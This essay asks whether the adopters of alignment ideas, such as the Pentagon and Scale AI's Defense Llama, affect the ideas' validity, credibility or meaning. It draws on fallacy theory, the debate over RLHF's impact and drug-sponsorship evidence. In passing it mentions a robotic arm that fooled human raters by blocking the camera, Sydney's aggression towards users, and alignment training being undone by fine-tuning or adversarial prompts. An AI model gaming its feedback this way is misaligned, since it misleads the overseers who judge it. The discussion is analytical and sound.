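# Does it matter who adopts an AI safety idea? Validity, credibility and meaning in dual-use and co-opted alignment research

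## What a new adopter could change about a safety idea

In the US Department of War's AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior Pentagon leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means making an AI system try to do what its designers or users intend. People in the field have tended to see their work as protecting humanity. Ball and Hackemann (2026), who count themselves as part of the field, describe in *Position* a community that has "always been confident that we are on the right side of history". Hegseth used that community's term to explain why the Pentagon should not slow down.

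The US Navy has since put the same trade-off into its own strategy, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. Companies and other governments have also taken up the terms and techniques of alignment and AI safety. Albergotti (2026), in *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies*, reported that Hegseth's sentence worried AI safety advocates, including some at Anthropic, an AI company then in a growing dispute with the Pentagon. Someone with this worry might conclude that the ideas were wrong all along, that the people who report them deserve less trust, that the words have lost their meaning, or that the work does harm. Evidence for one of these conclusions often doesn't support the others.

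### The basic terms

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) gives a common technical definition, under which an AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. The definition does not require those wants to be good or specify whose wants count. A chatbot's designers may want it to refuse questions about explosives while a user wants an answer, and no model can satisfy both. Calling a model "aligned" is therefore incomplete without identifying its principal, the person or body whose intentions it is aligned with.

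Some writers want alignment to mean more than obedience. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper for defence readers from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses the narrow sense but mentions a broader one that includes the ethics of a system's effects on society.

Misalignment is different from incompetence. A system's capabilities are what it can do, whatever its goals. Improving them will usually fix incompetence, but it won't fix a wrong goal. CNAS gives the example of a targeting system that has learned to target the wrong things. Greater capability may only make it better at finding them.

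Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a widely used alignment method. Developers ask people to judge a model's answers, often by choosing the better of two. They use the judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people will prefer. Then they adjust the original model over many rounds so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. Whoever selects and briefs the judges has a lot of influence over what the model learns. The method can also teach the wrong behaviour. In one experiment that CNAS recounts, researchers used human feedback to train a robotic arm to grasp objects, but the arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the people watching the video.

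Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with an AI system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes it as harm in which the user supplies the harmful objective and the system need not diverge from the user's intention. Showing that the AI made a difference requires comparing what the user achieved with what the same user could have done without it.

Safety is a much older term, and engineers mean something else by it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) uses the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international standard, which is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". The risk is to people, the environment or important assets, and engineers judge it for a stated use, against a threshold set beforehand. Safety Integrity Levels are one way to specify such thresholds. At level 1, a safety function may fail 1 to 10 per cent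 of the times it is needed; at level 4, it may fail 0.001 to 0.01 per cent of the time. A safety case is the structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for its stated use.

A system can be unsafe without being misaligned. In 1991 a timing error in the software of a Patriot missile battery let an incoming Scud through at Dhahran, and 28 American soldiers died. CNAS describes this as a failure of conventional software, which has no learned goal that could be wrong. A system can also endanger people because it does exactly what its principal intends, and Khlaaf and Myers West insist that safety must cover such hazards too.

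### Claims, methods and words

An adopter is a person or organization that takes up an existing idea. The idea may be a claim, which is true or false; a method, which works or fails at a given task; or a word, which people can use in different senses.

Hegseth's sentence contains a claim that alignment researchers would recognise, that imperfect alignment carries risks, and his own claim that slowness carries greater ones. A planner who agrees with him accepts one of alignment research's premises but disputes how much weight it deserves. In DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024), Dan Tadross, who ran federal business at the AI company Scale AI, had already argued that not adopting the technology was riskier than adopting it, though he added "in a measured and responsible way".

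Defense Llama, the product Tadross was presenting, shows a method passing to a new adopter. Scale AI started from Llama 3, Meta's general-purpose model. Tadross explained that models built for the public refuse many questions about warfare, and that an officer running an exercise who is advised to seek a diplomatic solution will slam the laptop closed. So his team trained the model further on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policy. They used RLHF to set its tone, with many examples based on the intelligence community's style guides. The question in the demonstration was which munition to select to destroy a hardened structure while limiting damage to a nearby civilian facility. Defense Llama produced a long answer about the factors to consider, while a commercial model alongside it returned an apology and a suggestion to look elsewhere.

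The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office keeps a lexicon that defines alignment as "a measure of whether artificial intelligence models represent human preferences or values" in their behaviour and outputs. It cites the keyword list of BIG-bench, a collection of language model tests that Google researchers created. Hegseth's strategy does not define the term, as CNAS points out. Elsewhere in the strategy, he uses the verb in its ordinary sense, for policy guidance that "aligns with the directives" in the memo.

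"Imperfect alignment" could therefore mean that a model pursues goals its commanders never gave it, or, following the lexicon, that its outputs do not reflect human values. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a third usage, in which an aligned system is one that reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. In that sense, Hegseth was telling his staff to tolerate some unreliable software. He is very unlikely to have meant models that refuse lawful military requests, because in the same memo he calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which would remove that risk rather than accept it. The sentence appears in a paragraph about the pace of deployment, which best fits a reference to unreliable or unpredictable models. But the text does not establish which meaning he intended, and how alarming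 the sentence is depends a good deal on that.

### Four things that adoption might affect

Validity is whether a claim is true, or whether a method does what people claim it does. The robotic arm would have learned the same trick in a military laboratory, but a new adopter can change the task. CNAS warns that developers have mostly tried to make models helpful, honest and harmless, whereas national security work routinely calls for withholding information, deception and the discriminate use of force. A method with a good record in chatbots may not work as well in national security. That wouldn't invalidate its record in chatbots, but the claim that it also works for the new task needs a separate test.

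Credibility is how much reason an outsider has to believe a claim, given who reports it and how they checked it. Tadross worked for the seller and ran the comparison himself. His comparison shows that Defense Llama answered where another model refused, but it is weak evidence of whether those answers were good or bad.

The clearest change of meaning is in another Pentagon term, "responsible AI". The department used to explain it through five principles: AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed translating "equitable" as managing bias and "governable" as safe. In a section of his memo that claims to clarify "Responsible AI", Hegseth rejects models with ideological "tuning" and orders officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. This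 didn't make any finding about AI false, but a supplier who still reads the term by the older principles will misunderstand what the department wants.

The consequences are the good or harm that the work does. Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions. Ball and Hackemann cite reports that China's internet regulator requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must decline, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The same training technique can work equally well in both cases. A critic who objects to the Chinese use does not dispute the validity of refusal training. The objection depends on the training being effective, since a filter that did not work would not withhold information from anyone.

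### Patrons and adopters

A military can also be a patron of research, meaning a person or body that pays for or commissions work before its results exist. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced one such programme, In the Moment, in *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022). DARPA wanted to "quantify the alignment of algorithms with trusted human decision-makers" in situations where experts disagree and no right answer exists, beginning with the triage of wounded soldiers.

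The programme's designers borrowed their approach from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where the edge of an organ lies, so researchers compare an algorithm's line with the range of lines that experts have drawn. If it falls within that range over many trials, they call the algorithm comparable to a human. In the Moment was to do the same with decisions. Researchers would give trusted people difficult scenarios, record the attributes that characterise their choices, and see where an algorithm's responses fell among them. Triage professionals would then review decisions from an aligned algorithm, a baseline algorithm and a human, without knowing which was which, and might be asked which one they would delegate to. DARPA (2023) later named Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology as the contractors that would characterise the human decision-makers, and Kitware and Parallax Advanced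 Research as those that would build the algorithms.

DARPA therefore helped choose both the research question and the measure of success. In this programme, alignment means resembling decision-makers whom the military trusts, and success depends partly on whether professionals would hand a decision over to an algorithm. Someone who adopts a finished result cannot influence it in this way, but can still decide where to apply it and how to describe it. This difference mostly affects credibility. A funder's interests might have shaped a finding, so outsiders have reason to examine how the researchers reached it. The blind comparison DARPA planned is one way to address that concern, because a judge who does not know which decision came from the aligned algorithm cannot favour it.

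The Pentagon can commission research that also builds on existing work. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025), which it commissioned through In the Moment, cites and partly relies on early papers on RLHF, which AI companies had developed for their own purposes. The paper acknowledges DARPA's support and states that its views are not those of the government. Patrons can also be civilian. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving supported *Off Target*, in which CNAS recommends that federal agencies, including DARPA, pay for more alignment research.

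### "It works for anyone" and "it is hollow"

Research is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, even before anyone exploits it. (Some writers instead use the term for research that advances alignment and general ability together.) Co-option occurs when people take over a group's terms or methods for purposes that the group did not have or would reject. Defense Llama is good evidence that RLHF is dual-use in the broad sense that it serves both military and civilian customers, whatever one thinks of military use. It is more doubtful that Scale AI co-opted anything, because Meta announced on the day of the demonstration that it was making its Llama models available for US defence work, and the many people who have developed RLHF never formed one group with one purpose.

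Critics raise an objection under each heading. One is that alignment methods work for anyone who uses them. Ball and Hackemann call these methods "purpose-agnostic tools" because whoever defines the values decides whether the resulting system serves safety or oppression. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make a related argument about artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical future AI that would outdo humans at virtually all intellectual work. They argue that someone could use such a system to seize power only if it reliably pursued their goals, so the worst kinds of deliberate misuse require a good deal of alignment.

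Khlaaf and Myers West make nearly the opposite complaint, that the adopted ideas lost their substance, and they accuse different people. They argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations took "safety", "safety case" and "red-teaming" from established engineering and security practice and loosened the definitions, until a military system could display "a veneer of safety" without meeting any accepted threshold. In their account, the AI safety field is the adopter, and safety engineers are the group that lost control of its terms.

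The dual-use charge and the charge of hollowness can both be right because they are mostly about different things. The dual-use charge concerns methods, and is supported by proof that a method works, while the charge of hollowness concerns words and the assurances that people give with them. One product could deserve both charges. According to Tadross, further training made Defense Llama answer requests that other models refuse. Scale AI's *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense* also promises testing to ensure that responses "meet performance, reliability, and safety requirements". Khlaaf and Myers West would want to know what failure rate that allows, in which use, and who decided that it was tolerable, and the promise itself doesn't include these details.

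Sometimes the charges do apply to the same method, because how well a method works is a matter of degree. Ball and Hackemann concede that alignment training is shallower than changes to the data a model first learns from, and that further training or adversarial prompts can undo it. RLHF could easily be good enough for a censor, who may only need most people to fail to get an answer most of the time, but not nearly good enough for an officer who relies on a model to tell a hospital from a barracks. The officer needs a far lower failure rate, even while an enemy is trying to break the system.

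## Whether an adopter can make an idea false

Someone who distrusts the Pentagon might read Hegseth's memo and conclude that alignment research was mistaken all along. The general form of this argument is that an idea is wrong because a harmful or self-interested organization has adopted it.

Neither premise is about the content of the idea, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The argument needs a further premise, that anything a harmful or self-interested body adopts is false. With it, the argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. But the added premise is plainly untrue, since embezzlers use arithmetic and invading armies use trigonometry.

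Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, describes the same problem with arguments that attack a belief through its causes. A critic can always make such an argument valid by adding a general premise, but usually has no good reason to think the premise is true. Ward imagines a man who believes that the cube root of 27 is 3 only because he hit his head as a child. This true belief is a counterexample to the general premise that beliefs caused by childhood head injuries are always false.

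A more careful critic might claim only that harmful bodies mostly adopt false ideas. For that to be true, their way of forming beliefs would have to be anti-reliable, meaning that it produces falsehoods much more often than truths. *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) distinguishes such methods from haphazard ones, which are merely unreliable. Someone who settles yes-or-no questions by shaking a magic eight-ball still gets about half of them right, so learning that a belief came from the ball is no reason to think it false. Anti-reliable methods are rare. Klement's examples include teenagers determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe.

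The same reasoning applies to adopters. Suppose that 60 of 100 available methods work, and a ministry picks ten at random. On average six of the ten will work, so an outsider learns nothing about any of them from the choice. Adoption would count against a method only if the ministry were more likely to adopt methods that fail than methods that work. An organization that intends to use a method has an obvious reason to prefer one that works, though it may choose badly. The critic has a better case with slogans, because a slogan can be useful to an adopter whether or not it is true. But if an adopter picks slogans for convenience, regardless of their truth, its choice is no more evidence against them than the eight-ball's answer would be.

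### Genetic fallacy, ad hominem and guilt by association

The genetic fallacy is one mistake of this kind. *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), a chapter in a handbook of bad arguments, describes it as advocating a conclusion "based solely on origin". The standard example is the chemist August Kekulé, who claimed to have discovered the ring structure of benzene while dreaming of a snake that bit its own tail. The dream is not evidence for or against the ring structure, as The Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* points out, so chemists had to test the hypothesis.

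An ad hominem argument concerns the person who is arguing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* lists three versions, in which a critic cites the arguer's bad character (abusive), interests (circumstantial), or failure to follow their own advice (*tu quoque*, Latin for "you too"). If industrialists produce studies showing that their factories pollute within legal limits, the studies may be sound even though they serve the industrialists' interests.

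Guilt by association discredits an idea or its supporters because of who else is associated with them. *Guilt by Association Fallacy*, an online writing guide from Excelsior OWL, gives the example of two politicians who support the same bill for free school lunches, one of whom is corrupt. An opponent who uses the corrupt politician to discredit the other has not addressed whether the bill is a good one.

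All three mistakes are easy to make about alignment. Rejecting RLHF because AI companies developed it to sell chatbots would be the genetic fallacy. Rejecting the claim that slowness is the greater risk just because Hegseth made it would be an ad hominem. Rejecting alignment research because Hegseth borrowed its vocabulary would be guilt by association. This last case is closest to the argument from adoption, since he neither invented the idea nor argued for it. The categories overlap. LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy* describes a president who dismisses a senator's argument as "politically motivated", and treats both "ad hominem" and "genetic fallacy" as correct labels for the error.

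Facts about people are still sometimes relevant. According to the Fallacy Files, a speaker's honesty matters for testimony but not for argument. Dan Tadross's interest in selling Defense Llama weakens his testimony about the product but not his argument against delay, because anyone can check the reasoning. The philosopher Douglas Walton went further, according to Scientific American, and proposed that fallacies such as the ad hominem are corruptions of good forms of argument.

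### Discovery and justification

The idea of a genetic fallacy draws on a distinction that the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach made famous in 1938. It separates the context of discovery, which is how someone came to think of an idea and is studied by psychologists and historians, from the context of justification, which is how the facts support it. Kekulé's dream belongs to the first and the chemists' tests to the second. Ward cites Ronald Giere's suggestion that the distinction also had a political point in the 1930s. If a scientist's personal characteristics have nothing to do with the validity of a hypothesis, there can be no "Jewish" or "Aryan" science.

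Some thinkers have treated a belief's origin as a reason to reject it. Sigmund Freud traced the belief that good is rewarded after death to the helplessness of childhood, and concluded that people are not justified in holding it. Ward also mentions the feminist theorist Jane Flax, who thinks that a belief's having come from a man embedded in a patriarchal society can be enough reason to reject it as distorted. Ward thinks such critiques are often fallacious but still useful in the course of an inquiry.

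Klement's defence of arguments from origin is narrower and, I think, harder to reject, because he starts by conceding his opponents' main point.

Whether a belief is true depends only on its content. If the cat is on the mat, the belief that it is there is true whether a priest or a convict holds it. But how someone came to hold a belief can be evidence of whether it is true. If the cat's being on the mat caused someone to believe it was there, the belief must be true. If they formed the belief by looking from a few feet away in broad daylight, it is very probably true. Arguments of the same form can also show that a belief is false, but they seldom apply because facts rarely cause people to believe their opposites. Klement's example is an elaborate set of mirrors that makes a cat under the mat appear to be on top of it.

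He also allows a more practical use for origins, which is answering someone else's argument. Suppose a vendor argues that alignment methods must work because the best explanation for the Pentagon's adopting them is that its experts found them reliable. A critic can fairly reply that pressure to deploy AI quickly explains the decision better. If the critic is right, the vendor's argument fails. The methods may still work, but the vendor will need another way to show it.

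### Why adoption is weaker ground than origin

The arguments Klement counts as sound all depend on a causal link between what produced a belief and whether it is true. A corrupt origin can damage an idea through that link, for instance if a sponsor's wishes shaped an experiment. Adoption comes too late to have this effect. OpenAI researchers published their first RLHF results in 2017, and nothing the Pentagon decided in 2026 could change what happened in those experiments.

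A finding may be true even if its origin is very bad. The philosopher Maarten Boudry recounts that German scientists under the Nazis were among the first to establish that smoking causes cancer. Hitler, who intensely disliked smoking, gave his own money to an institute for research into the dangers of tobacco. When Western countries later considered smoking bans, the tobacco industry was quick to bring up this history. The industry had stronger grounds for objecting than critics of military adoption have, because Hitler had funded the research, but the finding was still true.

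Adoption can still reveal something about an idea. If a censor chooses one filter over another because it blocks more political speech, the choice is evidence of what the filter does, but doesn't change it. Adoption can also make a claim false if the claim is about adoption itself. For example, if a research group promises that only responsible laboratories will ever use its technique, the promise is false if even one irresponsible user adopts it.

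### Critch's argument about social effects

That last possibility matters because many claims about AI safety are partly claims about who will use the work. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that no technical advance in safety or alignment is safe in itself, because its effect depends on the human environment in which it is used. People can ask an obedient AI to help them build a dangerous one, and they already use obedient AIs as coding assistants. Tools for understanding a model's internals help developers work faster, which could intensify a race between them. A truthful AI will also give true answers to someone building something unsafe.

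Critch adds that alignment advances almost always bring powerful AI closer, because companies use them almost immediately to ship products. He doesn't assume this is bad, because if artificial general intelligence arrived much later, a huge stock of computing power might already be available to it, and the change could be more abrupt. He argues that nobody can tell whether a piece of research helps humanity without some model of how people will apply it.

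*AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* as Britain prepared to hold an AI safety summit, had made a similar complaint, calling the field's prevailing technical agenda inadequate. Critch's version explains why the recipient matters without committing any of the fallacies. On Klement's account, a fact about a person is irrelevant to a claim unless it bears on the claim's content. Unlike "This method reduces the error rate," the statement "This method makes humanity safer" is a claim about what people will do with the method, so the identity of those people is part of its content.

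Several commenters on the post disagreed with Critch. One objected that his conclusion depends on how one defines alignment. If an obedient AI destroys the world on its user's orders, this commenter would say that researchers succeeded in aligning it and that things went wrong anyway. The same commenter thought it could make sense to work on obedience without worrying about who would apply it. Someone who believes that the difficulty of specifying safe goals is a much larger danger than obedience to the wrong people can expect the work to help on balance. Another commenter called the view that Critch rejects "weakly true", arguing that almost no human misuse could be worse than a superintelligent AI completely out of control.

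These replies have some force against the practical advice, since a researcher may reasonably decide that one danger is far greater than another, but they don't refute the logical point. A researcher who judges that the wrong people are a smaller problem than the wrong goals has to estimate what people would do with an obedient AI, and that estimate is already a social model, if a crude one.

Other readers looked for research that would be an exception. One proposed aligning AI with human flourishing, since an obedient or truthful AI still defers to whatever the user wants. Critch agreed with the aim but answered that nobody can check whether technical work will serve it without knowing how individuals, businesses and governments will use the results. Another reader suggested public demonstrations such as BadLlama, which concerned the safeguards on Meta's Llama models, because they improve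 the field's safety culture. A third replied that this benefit depends on publication, since a shady company could keep the same research to itself and use it to get around the safeguards.

Another commenter wrote that the dual-use nature of alignment research should not become an excuse for avoiding it. Critch's argument does not support that excuse. If the value of research depends on its recipients, a bad recipient is a drawback to weigh against the benefits, which may still be larger.

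### Three claims about RLHF

How much the adopter matters depends on the claim, and people make very different claims about RLHF. The most modest is that it makes a model follow its raters' preferences. Researchers can test this by showing people answers from the model before and after training, without saying which is which, and counting how often they prefer the later ones. The claim may turn out false or only partly true, as when a robotic arm learned to look as if it were grasping an object. The result depends on the model, the raters and the training, not on the adopter's motives. If the Pentagon hires its own raters, researchers can use the same test to check whether the model follows those raters' preferences.

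A bolder claim is that RLHF makes a model harmless. Testing this requires a standard for what counts as harm, which the adopter may set. The developer of a public chatbot might treat advice on choosing a munition as harmful, while Scale AI, in demonstrating Defense Llama, treated the commercial model's refusal to give such advice as the failure. The same answer can therefore pass one standard and fail the other. But once adopters have set a standard, whether the model meets it is a matter of fact, and choosing a new standard doesn't change how the model did on the old one. Whether they should keep using the word "harmless" is a separate question about meaning.

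The most ambitious claim is that RLHF makes the world safer. Whether this is true depends partly on who adopts RLHF, and researchers have debated it at length.

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explains that he saw it as a basic solution that researchers had to build before they could make progress on harder problems. For example, people cannot always judge whether an AI's action will have good consequences, and an AI might behave well until it is too late to stop it. Several more ambitious alignment proposals use the same components as RLHF, and he hoped that a working version of RLHF would encourage people to pursue them. He did not claim that all RLHF research is good, and he rejected any vague association between progress in RLHF and progress in alignment.

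The main charge against Christiano was that RLHF made AI systems more useful and profitable, and so hastened the arrival of dangerous ones. He answered that RLHF mattered little to revenue at the time, that imitation learning, in which a model copies examples of good behaviour, worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed RLHF eventually. He also thought that holding it back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then catch up more suddenly. His "wild" guess was that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

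Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the comments, one critic said that RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. Christiano gave more credit to the chat format, the ease of access and improvements in the underlying models. He compared two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which was trained on good examples, and text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, and said the difference between them was modest. The comparison isn't clean because, as other commenters noted, OpenAI may also have used different data for the two.

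The two sides moved closer when they compared estimates. The critic guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, which would make $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano was willing to accept that range. He estimated that, without the release of ChatGPT, artificial general intelligence would come one to four weeks later. The critic still thought the harm was greater, because much of the new money would go directly towards general intelligence, making each dollar perhaps three to five times as harmful as other AI investment, and because ChatGPT might have set off a race. All of these figures are guesses, and both sides treated them that way.

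They also disagreed about what companies would have done without RLHF. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became aggressive towards users, the critic took it as an example of a product trained with the next best technique and called it "economically unviable". This is good evidence that RLHF mattered commercially only if the critic, an outsider, guessed correctly how Microsoft had trained the system. Christiano believed that John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have built RLHF or something equally good without him. The critic replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety, and might not have done the work if someone had persuaded him that it would speed up commercialization.

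Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF made no difference if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing things sooner and differently matters a great deal in science, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. His reply is sound, but timing matters for the harms too. If his work brought RLHF forward by a year, researchers had an extra year to study its failures and companies had an extra year to sell what it made possible. Whether the benefit outweighed the harm depends largely on how each group used that year.

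In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger describes a "ditch of danger" that comes with partial success at alignment. Nobody has much incentive to deploy a badly aligned system, but as alignment improves, the system becomes useful enough to deploy before it becomes trustworthy. A company that deploys it keeps the profit while everyone shares the risk. If he is right, a method could do exactly what its inventors claim and still make the world less safe for a while, because companies would use it to deploy systems that are not yet trustworthy.

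Whether RLHF was a net good remains unresolved, and more data may not settle it, because nobody can observe how AI would have developed without Christiano's work. The estimates from 2023 don't capture the method's total effect well, since they mostly concern how much sooner powerful AI will arrive. They leave out Ball and Hackemann's later complaint about who defines a model's values, which would matter even if RLHF had not sped anything up. Military use is another factor, but anyone who thinks it makes RLHF a net harm would need to show what the Pentagon can do with RLHF that it couldn't have done with the next best technique, and then weigh that against what everyone else has gained from the method.

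## When a patron's or adopter's interest is evidence about a result

Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. Because he was estimating harm he might have caused, an outsider could fairly give his guess less weight than the same guess from someone with nothing at stake, but his stake doesn't make the number wrong. An interest can make a report less informative even if nobody lies, because people who want a particular answer often have some control over how researchers look for it.

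### How an interest gets into a result

A patron can start by choosing which question gets studied. At the end of the 1950s TRG, a small American research company, asked the Pentagon's research agency, then called ARPA, for $300,000 to work on lasers and got $999,000. The agency had more money than it could easily spend and was interested in beam weapons, among other things (Bromberg 1988, *The Birth of the Laser*). The extra money could speed up work on lasers and draw effort away from other physics, but it didn't affect whether a given material would lase.

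A patron's or adopter's interest can also affect how a test is designed. Scale AI demonstrated Defense Llama on a question that commercial models tend to refuse. A test of whether the advice was sound might have had a different result, since a model that refuses at least gives no bad advice.

Selective publication can mislead people even when every published figure is accurate. If a useless method has a 10 per cent chance of appearing to work in any one test, a company that runs six independent tests has a 47 per cent chance of at least one apparent success (1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47). It can then describe that test truthfully without publishing the others.

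Outsiders could catch some of this if they could see the work, but patrons often limit what they can see. ARPA's contract with TRG was secret, though the company's Gordon Gould presented some unclassified calculations from it at a conference in June 1959. Drug companies rarely share their data. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* counts the data as available to others in only 5 of 409 trials with industry funding, and the full protocol, which sets out how researchers planned to run the trial, as available in 359. For the 404 trials without available data, outsiders had no access or had to find another way to get it.

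### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much an interest should matter. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an outsider thinks a new alignment method is as likely to work as not, so the starting probability is 0.5. A disinterested laboratory then reports that the method works. The outsider believes that such a laboratory would report success with probability 0.8 if the method works and 0.1 if it doesn't. The new probability is

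(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.40 / 0.45 ≈ 0.89.

Now suppose the report comes from the company that sells the method. The probability of a reported success rises slightly, to 0.9, if the method works, and much more, to 0.45, if it doesn't. The same calculation then gives a 0.67 probability that the method works. The 0.45 need not imply fraud, because the company that ran six tests and published the best one had a slightly higher chance of an apparent success.

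| What the outsider learns | Probability if the method works | Probability if it doesn't | Ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A disinterested laboratory reports success | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.89 |
| An interested party reports success | 0.9 | 0.45 | 2 | 0.67 |
| An organization adopts the method at a high cost to itself | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.75 |
| An organization adopts the label | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 |

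Only the ratio between the two probabilities matters. The seller's report is much weaker evidence than the laboratory's, but it still supports the method. An outsider who concludes from it that the method probably fails has made a mistake close to the genetic fallacy.

In this example, costly adoption is better evidence than the seller's report. An organization that spends its own money on a method and then relies on it will suffer if it fails, so it has a reason to check first. How much better this evidence is depends on why the organization adopted the method. If the Pentagon would have deployed a model this year whether or not it worked well, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the deployment is hardly evidence. Adopting a label requires neither spending money nor relying on a method. Hegseth could have written "imperfect alignment" in his memo whether or not any alignment method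 worked, so his use of the term leaves the probability at 0.5.

A missing report can also be informative. If the outsider knows that the company tested the method and hears of no success, the probability falls to 0.15, slightly lower than the 0.18 that would follow if the disinterested laboratory reported no success. This inference depends on knowing that the test took place, so a public register of planned tests would help. Outsiders would then know about a test even if it failed and the company did not report it.

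### What sponsorship does to drug trials

Real values for these probabilities are hard to find. Medicine has the best evidence, because researchers have spent decades comparing company-funded studies with other studies. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes the usual method, which is to take the trials in one area of treatment, or of one class of drugs or devices, group them by declared source of funding, and compare the outcomes.

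Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 systematic review, combined 75 papers of this kind, covering more than 8,000 trials. Two assessors screened the papers, extracted the data and judged the risk of bias. They reported most findings as risk ratios, where a ratio above 1 means that an outcome is more common in industry-sponsored studies than in other studies.

The ratio for favourable results on whether a treatment worked was 1.27 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 60 of every 100 independent studies favoured the product, about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The ratio for favourable overall conclusions was 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51). Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. On harms, four papers gave a ratio of 1.37, but the interval (0.64 to 2.93) is too wide to support a firm conclusion.

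Cochrane did not find that companies run sloppier trials, which would have been the obvious explanation. Sponsored studies were no worse at randomizing patients, following them up or reporting all the outcomes they had measured. They were better at blinding, or keeping people from knowing who received which treatment (1.25, with an interval of 1.05 to 1.50). The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard checks don't explain. Those checks mostly cover how researchers carried out a study. A company could pass them and still compare its drug with a weak rival, or never publish a disappointing trial.

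Some of the favourable results could also have an innocent explanation, since companies pay for trials of products they already have good reason to think will work. But that doesn't explain well another of Cochrane's findings, that conclusions agreed with the study's own results less often in sponsored studies than in others (ratio 0.83, 0.70 to 0.98). If 90 of every 100 independent papers drew conclusions that matched their results, only about 75 of every 100 sponsored papers would. A better drug should improve the results and the conclusions together. The estimate comes from only six papers, but it suggests that readers can recover some of the lost credibility by reading the results and ignoring the summary.

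The survey of highly cited trials supports the same conclusion. Results favoured the sponsor in 279 of the 303 trials funded only by industry (92 per cent), and in 85 of the 106 that also had other funders (80 per cent). All of these trials had some industry funding, so they don't show what independent trials would have found. Researchers may also cite successful trials more often, which would raise both percentages.

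A doctor can't tell from these figures whether a particular drug works. Most of the favourable results might well be true. If independent studies would have been favourable 60 times in 100, most of the 76 favourable sponsored studies would have come out the same way under another funder, but the doctor can't know which ones.

### Company money in AI research

There is no good reason to think that Cochrane's ratio would be the same for AI companies' reports about their own safety methods. Even within medicine, it covers only clinical studies. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* warns that less is known about how industry funding affects basic research, though it calls the existing information "not reassuring".

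A comparable study of AI safety would need company tests and independent tests of the same method that measure success in similar ways. Clinical trials are often uniform enough for this. Alignment research is less so, because two papers can both report better "alignment" when one measured obedience to users and the other measured harmlessness. The funding categories are also harder to apply, because an AI company can be the funder, the author, the developer of the method and the owner of the model under test, whereas a drug company may pay a university to run a trial.

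Counting how many AI papers have company funding or company authors would be much easier. A high count would be good evidence that companies strongly influence which problems researchers work on. It would not show that the results are wrong, or even that they are more favourable than other people's, because a count doesn't compare outcomes. Nor would it show who influenced whom. Christiano's reasons for working on RLHF and his critics' complaint about its commercial value could both be true of the same paper, and its list of authors would not help us check either one.

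The concern that patrons shape research agendas is still serious. A company has an obvious reason to study problems that make its product unpleasant to use, such as rude or useless answers, and less reason to study whether anyone should build the product. Even if all of its findings were correct, the field would still know a lot about those problems and little about that question.

### Military money and American physics

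Historians of physics have argued since the 1980s about the US military, a patron with far more control over a field than any drug company has. Paul Forman began the dispute in 1987 with *Behind Quantum Electronics*, an article about the physics that led to the laser. It presents national security as the basis of American physical research between 1940 and 1960. According to Forman's figures, which Kaiser (2020) gives in the MIT lecture *Cold War Classroom*, the military supplied 96 per cent of the funds for academic physics research in 1949 and 98 per cent in 1954. These figures include the Atomic Energy Commission, which was nominally civilian but responsible for nuclear weapons. Total funding had also grown by a factor of 25 in about fifteen years.

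Forman thought that all this money had changed what physicists did. In a line Kaiser quotes, he wrote that they "pretended a fundamental character to their work that it scarcely had". He believed the military saw the work merely as an instrument.

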